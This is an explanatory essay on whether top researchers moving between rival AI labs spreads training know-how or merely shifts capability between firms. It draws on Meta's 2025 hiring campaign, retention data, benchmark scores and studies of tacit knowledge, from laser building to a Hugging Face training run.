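# Researcher mobility between rival AI labs and the spread of know-how

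## What is the disagreement about poaching between AI labs?

Poaching means recruiting people who work for a competitor, and the word doesn't imply anything unlawful. The competitors here are frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. On June 17, 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's work on its Gemini models, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. People in and around the industry disagree about the effects of such moves. OpenAI presumably gained and Google presumably lost, but it is much less clear whether the field as a whole benefited.

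Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He later helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, and left in frustration when the company was slow to turn it into a product (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). He co-founded a chatbot startup, Character.AI, and in 2024 Google brought him back, along with part of his team, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Observers credit him as a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). At OpenAI he will research how models are built (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI to research model building*).

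Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Kahn attributes the fall to the two departures, though stock markets were dropping worldwide at about the same time. Even without that wider drop, the share price would show only what investors expected Google to lose, not whether anyone else gained more than Google lost.

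### How labs train a frontier model, and why they publish little about it

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. In post-training, engineers refine the model with worked examples, human ratings and practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Both stages use compute, the computing power for training models and running experiments.

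Most of a lab's compute spending goes to experiments rather than the final training run, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Researchers try a change on a small model, test whether the benefit survives at a larger scale, and drop the change if it does not. Fortune (2026) explains that when the established labs complain of being "compute constrained", they mean they lack the data center capacity to do exploratory research, train their newest models and serve customers at the same time.

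Labs can also get more out of the chips they have through algorithmic progress, the development of better methods that yield the same capability from less compute. A lab that halves the compute a model needs can train it at half the cost, or use the savings to train a better one. These methods are part of a lab's know-how, its practical knowledge of how to train models. Know-how also includes choices of data and settings, and the memory of what failed. Some of it is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down and passes mainly through people working together.

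Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it while Shazeer was still at Google. His best-known idea therefore reached OpenAI years before he did, without anyone having to change jobs. Labs now share far less of such work, because a published method helps competitors who paid nothing for it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a working paper that tracks 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, reports that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. In 2024, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, in remarks collected in New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation driven by mistaken business imperatives?* (2024). He blamed both OpenAI's commercial secrecy and its heavy commitment to language models, so his figure, which is a guess, doesn't show how much harm secrecy alone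 did.

### What leaves with a researcher and what stays

Economists call a good rival when one user's share leaves less for others, as with chips. A training method is non-rival because any number of labs can use it at once.

A researcher who changes labs takes both know-how and working time to the new employer. Suppose lab A has found a change to training that halves the compute a certain result requires, and lab B has not. If one of A's researchers joins B and B adopts the change, both labs can use it, but A loses the hours the researcher now works for B. People who think mainly about the method will tend to see a gain for the field, while those who think mainly about the hours will see a transfer between labs.

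The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a lab can lose tacit knowledge that only one person has. If nobody else at lab A understands why a certain setting works, A loses that understanding when the person leaves. A well-known hire also brings more than methods. Axios, in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, lists judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. That last ability is largely rival, because a person who draws recruits to OpenAI is no longer drawing them to Google.

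It is unclear how much a single hire matters. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* criticizes the industry's fixation on stars and argues that teams do the most consequential work. If so, most of what made Gemini good stayed at Google with the team, the code and the records. Google DeepMind also still hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one it loses, down from about twelve in 2023, according to figures cited in Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

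### Spillovers, and the rules meant to contain them

When lab B benefits from research that lab A paid for, economists call it a knowledge spillover. Spillovers help the recipient and often the public, but a firm invests less in research or training when it expects others to capture the return, which is the hold-up problem. Pakes and Nitzan, in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of 'Rival' Enterprises*, trace the point back at least to Joseph Schumpeter in 1942: what a firm earns from research, and so how many researchers it employs, depends partly on how far it can keep the results to itself.

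Firms have two main legal tools for keeping researchers and their know-how. The first is a noncompete, a contract term that bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*, the economist Kate Reinmuth estimates that roughly 30 to 45 percent of the US private-sector workforce is under one. California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce noncompetes. The second tool is trade secret law, which protects valuable information from theft if the firm takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This law mostly limits what information people may use in a new job, rather than whether they may take the job.

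### The diffusion view

According to the diffusion view, poaching spreads know-how and so speeds progress across the field. Its premise comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that no legal protection can turn information entirely into property, because any productive use of it gives some of it away. He added: "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." More recently, the economists Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei have argued that a fluid labor market brings skilled inventors together and spreads the knowledge they use to develop new ideas.

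In AI, the argument is that several labs work on much the same problems in secret and so repeat one another's experiments. A newcomer who knows how an experiment came out can save the new employer from repeating it, freeing compute for unanswered questions. Methods that two labs found separately can also be combined in one model. Emma Rockall, Reinmuth's co-author, says in the interview with Smith that when employees move freely, firms can learn about a rival's technology and then improve on it. Reinmuth and Rockall found that patenting fell by about 14 percent within five years of an average-sized increase in how readily a state enforced noncompetes. That result covers US patenting in general and may not hold for frontier labs.

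Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author, has argued for the first step in the case of AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*, he said he expected no company to have technology that others lack, mainly because researchers change labs so often. He concluded that budgets and hardware would separate the labs, rather than ideas, but he did not say that researchers' moves speed up the field. The spread of ideas would bring the best models sooner only if secrecy had been holding the best labs back, which is close to what Chollet believes.

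The main objection to the diffusion view is the hold-up problem. If rivals can get a lab's results by hiring its researchers, the lab may cut its research, leaving less know-how to spread. It may also spend more on keeping people. Kahn notes that Google has awarded some researchers stock that vests on an accelerated schedule to stop rivals from luring them away. The diffusion view can still hold as long as labs profit from being first by a few months.

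### The reallocation view

The opposing position is that poaching changes which labs hold frontier capability but leaves the pace of progress about the same. This can be true even if know-how spreads when researchers move, because chips and researchers' time are also scarce, and a job change adds to neither. If a lab already has more promising ideas than it can test, another idea will have to wait.

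Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, supports part of this. Replying to Raschka on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he agreed that ideas flow pretty freely, but said that human effort and the culture of organizations are the bottleneck. If labs are short of effort, a researcher who moves relieves the shortage at one lab and worsens it at another. There may also be a net loss. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, and labs can end up "paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people".

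Epoch AI makes the fullest argument along these lines in an essay on whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. These smaller labs can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is loosely called distillation. Only invention gives them a chance of overtaking the frontier, meaning the capability of the best existing models. Copying, whether through gossip, hiring or reconstruction from public information, mainly helps them get closer to the frontier without advancing it. Copying is also slow, because a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. Know-how also flows in both directions, since some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller labs such as Mistral AI and others go the opposite way.

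That essay is about labs with very unequal compute, however, and Shazeer moved between two of the richest. If OpenAI learns a method from Google, it has enough compute to build on it at once. Epoch AI also grants that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later, and a defender of the diffusion view could base their case on that point while accepting nearly everything else in the essay. The two sides disagree about what the leading labs run short of first. Spreading ideas should speed up progress at the frontier if labs run short of ideas first, but it should do little if they first run short of compute or hours of skilled work.

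### Better matches

Poaching could also raise total output without spreading any knowledge, by moving people to the labs where they work best. If a researcher would do ten units of useful work a year at one lab and fourteen at another, moving to the second lab adds four units a year to the field's total, even though the first lab loses ten.

Shazeer's first exit from Google looks like a case of this. He wanted to release a chatbot, Google hesitated, and he built one elsewhere. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that Jumper would have left unless the scientific opportunity at Anthropic seemed better. Kahn also reports that current and former DeepMind employees describe it as bureaucratic and highly risk-averse. How much researchers get done also depends on their access to compute, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach, all of which top researchers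 say they care about, according to Axios.

Money makes it harder to infer that researchers move to where they will be more productive. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had given a public reason for moving by late June, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market, which could make their employees' shares very valuable. In an ordinary labor market, a higher offer suggests that the worker is more productive in the new job. But an AI lab might bid just as high because being first to a product is worth billions, even if the researcher would do equally good work in either place and the field would therefore gain nothing from the move.

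### What each view predicts

| | Diffusion | Reallocation | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between labs | Narrows as know-how evens out | Moves in favor of whichever lab is hiring | No set direction |
| Pace of the best models | Faster | About the same | Somewhat faster, if the people who move work on frontier models |
| Old employer's output after a departure | Loses the leaver's own work but keeps the know-how | Falls by about as much as the new employer's rises | Falls by less than the new employer's rises |

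A narrowing gap between labs is weak evidence for diffusion, because reallocation also narrows the gap when a trailing lab hires from the leader. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Gemini closed in on ChatGPT after Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, but he came from Character.AI, so his hiring did not bring OpenAI's know-how to Google. Whatever he contributed to the catch-up came from his own work and experience, and perhaps from what his startup had learned.

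The old employer's output is better evidence for deciding between the views, but a slowdown can begin before a researcher leaves. Google's pace already looked slow when Shazeer left. Kahn observed that Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, would arrive about four months after the company's previous widely released frontier model, while Anthropic had released two significant updates and a new class of model in the same period. Researchers may leave because a lab is slowing down, and anyone who looked only at the months afterward would then wrongly conclude that the departure caused the slowdown. There is no comparison group for the pace of the best models, because there is no separate AI industry in which researchers stay at their labs.

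## Who has moved between the leading labs, and what did the hiring labs gain?

Meta ran the largest hiring campaign of 2025, and its results come closest to testing the two views. The company was falling behind that spring. Its Llama 4 models had underperformed, and it had repeatedly delayed the largest of them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but Meta had not. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

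On June 30 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven new researchers in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The eleventh was a former Google engineer who had moved to Sesame, a voice startup. They brought skills Meta lacked. Trapit Bansal had pioneered the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models, Shengjia Zhao had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data (training examples that models generate), and Jack Rae had been technical lead for Gemini's pretraining. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would start research on a new generation of models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so".

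### The record since mid-2025

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Meta replied that only Knight had belonged to its core team. Wagner's *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025) covered Zhao's appointment to that post in July. The Financial Times later reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI, even signing the paperwork, and that Meta had awarded the title in response. Meta's spokesman said Zhao had held a leading role from the start.

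Several well-known researchers have changed labs more than once, often by way of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

| Researcher | Recent employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI again from January 2026; left in June 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI again from January 2026; Meta from August 2026 |
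| Sam Schoenholz | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; OpenAI again from January 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI; Thinking Machines; reportedly OpenAI again from July 2026 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines; Meta from late 2025; leaving as of September 2026 |

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 but still could not keep these people. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest that the established labs could offer more cash and more chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else. The same person suggested that OpenAI may have timed its offers to disrupt the startup's fundraising. If so, OpenAI spent part of the money to hurt a competitor and got no extra research for that part.

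Accounts conflict over how Zoph left Thinking Machines. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he might leave, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Zoph left OpenAI for the second time in June, and his departure was still unexplained when Axios reported it.

Metz's moves had more potential to spread know-how than Zoph's and Schoenholz's. Metz worked at three competing labs within about eight months, and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) confirmed the last move, to Meta. Meta therefore gained someone with seven months of recent experience at OpenAI. Zoph and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, where they had first learned the lab's methods, so they probably brought it less that was new.

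John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed shortly afterward, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year, so rivals were recruiting from a group it had already largely broken up. Other departures created new companies. In August, Jeff Dean, the lab's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop.

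Fewer prominent researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese ones. Yonghui Wu left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Shunyu Yao left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. These hires can explain little of China's progress. Kahn and Goldman name DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the Chinese startups with competitive models, and say that Chinese labs are not competing with American ones for the same talent.

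### How many people have moved?

Public lists of moves disagree so widely that a reader could use them to support very different accounts of who is winning. Keenable, an automated research tool, produced several within about a week, all covering the period from January 2025 to late August or September 1, 2026. *The AI talent war* (2026) lists 46 moves, 19 of them into Meta. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists fewer moves overall, 41, but more into Meta, 24. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14, and its title describes a flow into OpenAI and Anthropic.

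All three lists depend on news reports and public announcements, so they cover people journalists have heard of. Zeki Data, the British firm behind Nolan's figures, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Most people who know how a lab trains its models could change jobs without any reporter noticing.

SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, used job profiles to measure the share of employees still at each company at the end of their second year. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The profiles also showed that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

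The retention rates are from before Meta's campaign. They cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They also include employees who do no research, and Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn has no separate listing for Meta's AI division. SignalFire relied on what people wrote in their own profiles and left out xAI because it was too new.

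A difference in lab size can also produce a lopsided ratio. Suppose one lab has 5,000 engineers, another has 500, and 1% of each lab's engineers leave for the other in a year. Fifty people go one way and five the other, a ratio of 10 to 1, even though each engineer was equally likely to switch. SignalFire doesn't mention adjusting for this in its notes on method, though it does say that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team made some of the imbalance predictable.

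SignalFire's next annual report (2026) did not update either measure, so Zeki's August 2026 figures are newer. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and about 40% elsewhere.

SignalFire's own hiring ratios for 2025, as reported by OODA Loop, were much lower. Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for every one it lost, OpenAI 2.18, Meta 2.07 and Google 1.17. The two sets of ratios cover different jobs and periods but rank the companies in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any gap.

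DeepMind may have gained specialists in language models and in systems that handle images and sound, even as their share of its staff fell. Zeki reports a net loss of this expertise because such specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind currently hires two people for each one who leaves, so for every 100 departures it would lose about 19 specialists and gain about 31.

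### What 535 million job records show

The largest study of movement among AI workers covers the wider economy. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) draws on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The researchers searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms. They recorded a link between two companies whenever someone left an AI job at one for a job at the other. They built a separate network of these links for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022.

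AI hiring became more concentrated. The tenth of firms with the most arrivals received 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring moved closer to the pattern in the rest of the labor market.

A few companies were taking more of the hires, but the firms at the center of the network still changed fairly often. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the top tenth stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the same ranking for non-AI workers.

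Central firms were also worth more. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its value the next year was about 2.3% higher, after the researchers accounted for its workforce, assets and cash. Firms that climbed sharply in the rankings averaged roughly 10% higher values than similar firms in the years after the climb. Their revenue also rose, but the evidence for higher profits was weak.

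This link to company value does not show that knowledge spread. Investors are judging only one company's prospects, as they were with Google's shares in June. If a firm hires a rival's best engineers and wins the rival's customers, its value rises even if the industry as a whole has gained no knowledge. Good prospects could also attract both engineers and investors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

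To isolate the effect of a firm's position, the researchers also removed changes that affected all firms in a given year. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but it would also remove any productivity gain that job moves gave every company, so the study can't distinguish the diffusion view from the reallocation view. It covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and it ends in 2022, before the current contest between labs had properly begun.

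### How close has Meta come to the frontier?

Meta's campaign offers a more direct test, because the company set a goal and has since released models that outsiders can measure. Its new division released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and still trailed the leaders on one coding benchmark (Fortune, 2026). Version 1.2 came out in August. On October 12, Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed the best performance available on personal and professional tasks of the kind it had struggled with in April (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

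Independent scores support the claim that Meta has caught up, or nearly so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index. VentureBeat reported the April scores, *Muse Spark 1.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the August scores, and *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the October scores.

| Date | Meta's best model | Highest score from another lab |
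|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, both 57 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

Scores from different rows are not comparable because the index changed. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 in August. On the April scale, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's leading model from the year before, scored 18. Meta therefore did most of its catching up before Muse Spark came out, within about ten months of Zuckerberg's memo.

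Muse Spark scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also merges many benchmarks, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning*. That put it above GPT-5.2, but OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.4. The score also predates Muse Wonder, which Vals, another testing company, ranked first on cybersecurity tasks in October, according to Forlini (2026) in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Meta went from well behind to a close second on one broad index in a little over fifteen months, which shows that it was catching up but not that it advanced the frontier.

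### People or chips?

The new researchers are only one possible explanation, because Meta was also buying far more computing equipment. It planned $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, 101% more than in 2025, according to Forlini. Its capital spending in 2023 was $28 billion. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center. The company had also reorganized its AI teams under new leaders. These changes all happened at one company over the same months, so there is no way to measure how much each contributed.

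One claim does suggest that better methods played a part. According to VibecodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, Meta says its rebuilt pretraining system could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, a saving that more chips alone could not produce. But the claim is Meta's own, and it doesn't show where the methods came from. The new staff may have brought them from OpenAI and Google, or developed them after arriving. Some of the saving may also have come from published research, or from fixing mistakes specific to Llama 4.

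Two other cases give a rough idea of what happens when a lab has skilled researchers or compute but not both. Before mid-2025, Meta had more compute than smaller labs could afford but had fallen behind them. Thinking Machines had experienced OpenAI researchers but probably too little compute, and by January 2026 it had released one product, a tool for adapting other developers' models. It was also a young company, and some employees were frustrated that its product plans were unclear. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that skilled researchers and compute are worth much more together than apart. If so, it may be impossible to say which of the two explains Meta's recovery.

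Labs could also catch up without hiring from American rivals. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points above Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta has continued to lose people it recruited. Several prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, once among the best-paid employees in the technology industry, put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models in September. If Meta's models stay near the frontier after many of the 2025 recruits have gone, that would suggest that colleagues absorbed what the recruits knew. If the models fall behind, Meta may have been depending on the recruits' own work.

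How far this know-how spreads beyond Meta depends partly on what the company publishes. It used to release its Llama models for others to download and modify, and it has done the same with a newer model, Muse Glimmer. The Wonder models are proprietary, so competitors can use them as customers but can't inspect them as they could Llama.

### Did OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI lost more of the researchers in Zuckerberg's memo than any other lab did, but the losses had no obvious effect on its models over the following year. GPT-5.4 shared the top score on the Artificial Analysis index in April 2026, and in August GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, two points behind the leader. OpenAI had released GPT-6 by October, when Chen reported a score of 53 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below Muse Wonder Full. The October gap is one result on one index, and it would be odd if departures in mid-2025 had left OpenAI level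 with the leaders in spring 2026 and set it back only that autumn.

The diffusion view predicts roughly this outcome, since OpenAI kept its methods when the researchers left. But OpenAI's research and engineering staff has also grown by about 97% a year since 2022, according to Nolan, and a lab growing that fast can cover the work of a small group of departing researchers, even very good ones. OpenAI might also have released better models, or released them sooner, if the group had stayed. A clear slowdown at OpenAI would have supported the reallocation view, but the absence of one is weaker evidence against it, because new hires could have hidden the loss.

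## What does a researcher know that papers and code do not contain?

When researchers left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, Meta's staff could already read every paper they had published, and OpenAI's code still belonged to OpenAI. Any knowledge Meta gained from hiring them had to be in their heads. The researchers could explain some of it in a sentence, such as that a certain method fails, but some is much harder to pass on.

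Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used the term "tacit" for knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to explain how. He argued that skilled people attend to the whole task and rely on the details without attending to them, so a cyclist who concentrates on each muscle rides worse. The same is true of intellectual skills. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to recognize it in a patient only by practicing at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that studying a skill closely can reveal some of its details, but held that the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

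### Building a laser from written instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, at which electric discharges usually collapse into arcs. The laser was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

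Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Of the twelve links that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the particulars but had never built a laser.

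Contact didn't guarantee success either. Visitors often went home, failed and had to call or visit again, because even the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, assumed it had to machine the electrodes very precisely, and could not do it. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

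Rivalry also limited what the laboratories shared. They let visitors in and answered their questions, but often volunteered nothing. One scientist described telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some of the failures were therefore due to caution among competitors, not the limits of written instructions. Collins also acknowledged picking a field that suited his argument. A British defense laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version of the laser, so strong laboratories might have developed the laser without help.

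### Secret knowledge and tacit knowledge

Collins later tried to separate what experts hide from what they cannot explain. He studied a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Physicists in Moscow had made it about twenty years before anyone in the West could match it. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they could not reproduce the result. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week the group succeeded. One of the Glasgow scientists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

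Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through this sort of contact:

- Concealed knowledge, which the expert could explain but prefers not to, or which a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge, which the expert can convey only by pointing or demonstrating.
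- Unrecognized knowledge, where the expert does something important without noticing and the learner picks up the habit.
- Uncognized knowledge, such as the ability to form sentences in a native language, which people have without knowing how they do it.

A researcher who changes labs can share concealed knowledge in one meeting, but passing on the rest of what papers and code leave out may take weeks of working side by side. When the researcher leaves, the old lab is less likely to lose knowledge of a secret than of an unrecognized habit, because other people there usually know the secret too.

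### Copying the atomic bomb

In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi applied these ideas to nuclear weapons, a far larger project. They argued in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing the weapons depends partly on skills that would die out if people stopped practicing them and passing them on. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The existing physics had clearly left out a great deal, though not all of it was tacit. For example, the laboratory also took on purifying plutonium, and it had to abandon one of its designs because of an unexpected property of that metal.

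Attempts to copy the atomic bomb are better evidence. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. They also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skills can explain only part of the delay.

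Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American one. The British case is the closest parallel to a lab that tries to catch up by hiring. Los Alamos had divided the work into narrow tasks across a large organization, and a few returning scientists could not recreate that organization.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines of code, but they insisted that they still needed human judgment. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. The two sociologists did not consider their evidence conclusive, and they accepted that someone might find a simpler route to a crude bomb.

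Training a model differs from these cases because software can be copied exactly. A lab that had a rival's code, data and machines could in principle repeat the rival's training run without understanding it, but one that has only hired a researcher from the rival has to rebuild those things itself.

### What a training run requires people to know

Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter in training a language model never reach the final paper. His employer, Hugging Face, which builds and shares open models, published an unusually frank account of one training run in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), for about a month on 384 specialized chips called GPUs. The training data contained 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of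 words. Frontier models are far larger, so the run can illustrate the kinds of know-how involved but not what the frontier labs know.

Knowledge of failed experiments is the easiest kind for one person to take to a new employer. The SmolLM3 team compared three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Muon and AdEMAMix beat the standard choice on a model of 1 billion parameters but broke down more often at 3 billion, so the team used the standard one. A researcher could tell a new employer this in a few seconds, but it might be wrong, because the team later found a bug that may have caused the breakdowns, though it has not confirmed this. Warnings like this probably go out of date within a few model generations as the software changes.

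It is harder to know which small-scale results will hold at larger scale. SmolLM3's training speed dropped sharply within hours of the full launch, which had not happened in tests. The full dataset had overloaded the storage system. The program that fed data to the model was also building an index that grew with the number of training steps, and the tests had run for few steps. An experienced researcher can bring a sense of which small tests to distrust, but the new lab needs compute and a team to check each suspicion. The next increase in scale may also expose problems nobody has seen.

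A researcher can easily remember a lab's data mixture, the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data, but reusing it at another lab is risky. Published research had recommended that a quarter of the training data be computer code. When Hugging Face tried this, the model got noticeably worse at English, and the team settled on 10%. It ran its main mixture tests on the full-size model, because a small model may do poorly on a mixture that works for a larger one. Even a rival's exact percentages may therefore not suit a new lab's model. The researcher would also have to leave the datasets behind, and the percentages become less useful whenever either lab changes its data.

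Keeping a long training run stable depends on both the team's past experience and its equipment. After Hugging Face replaced the faulty data program, the model's error rate began to jump around. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when its software had shuffled documents but not the passages within each batch. The team checked, found a similar problem and reshuffled the data in about an hour. Anyone who remembered the old bug could have taken that knowledge to another lab, but not the monitoring system or the spare machine kept ready with all 24 terabytes of data.

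This know-how can become outdated quickly. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. Someone who left OpenAI after GPT-4 would have known a stack that OpenAI had to change for GPT-4.5.

Debugging a large cluster relies even more on what the company has kept. After about 1 trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 performed worse than an older 1.7-billion-parameter Hugging Face model had at the same stage. The error rate looked normal, and the team noticed the problem only because it had saved copies of the older model throughout that model's training. It had already tested almost everything else that was new, so it suspected the code that splits a model across several GPUs. That code used the same random seed on each GPU, so starting values that should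 have been independent matched. The team fixed the bug within a day of spotting the gap, then restarted the run from the beginning.

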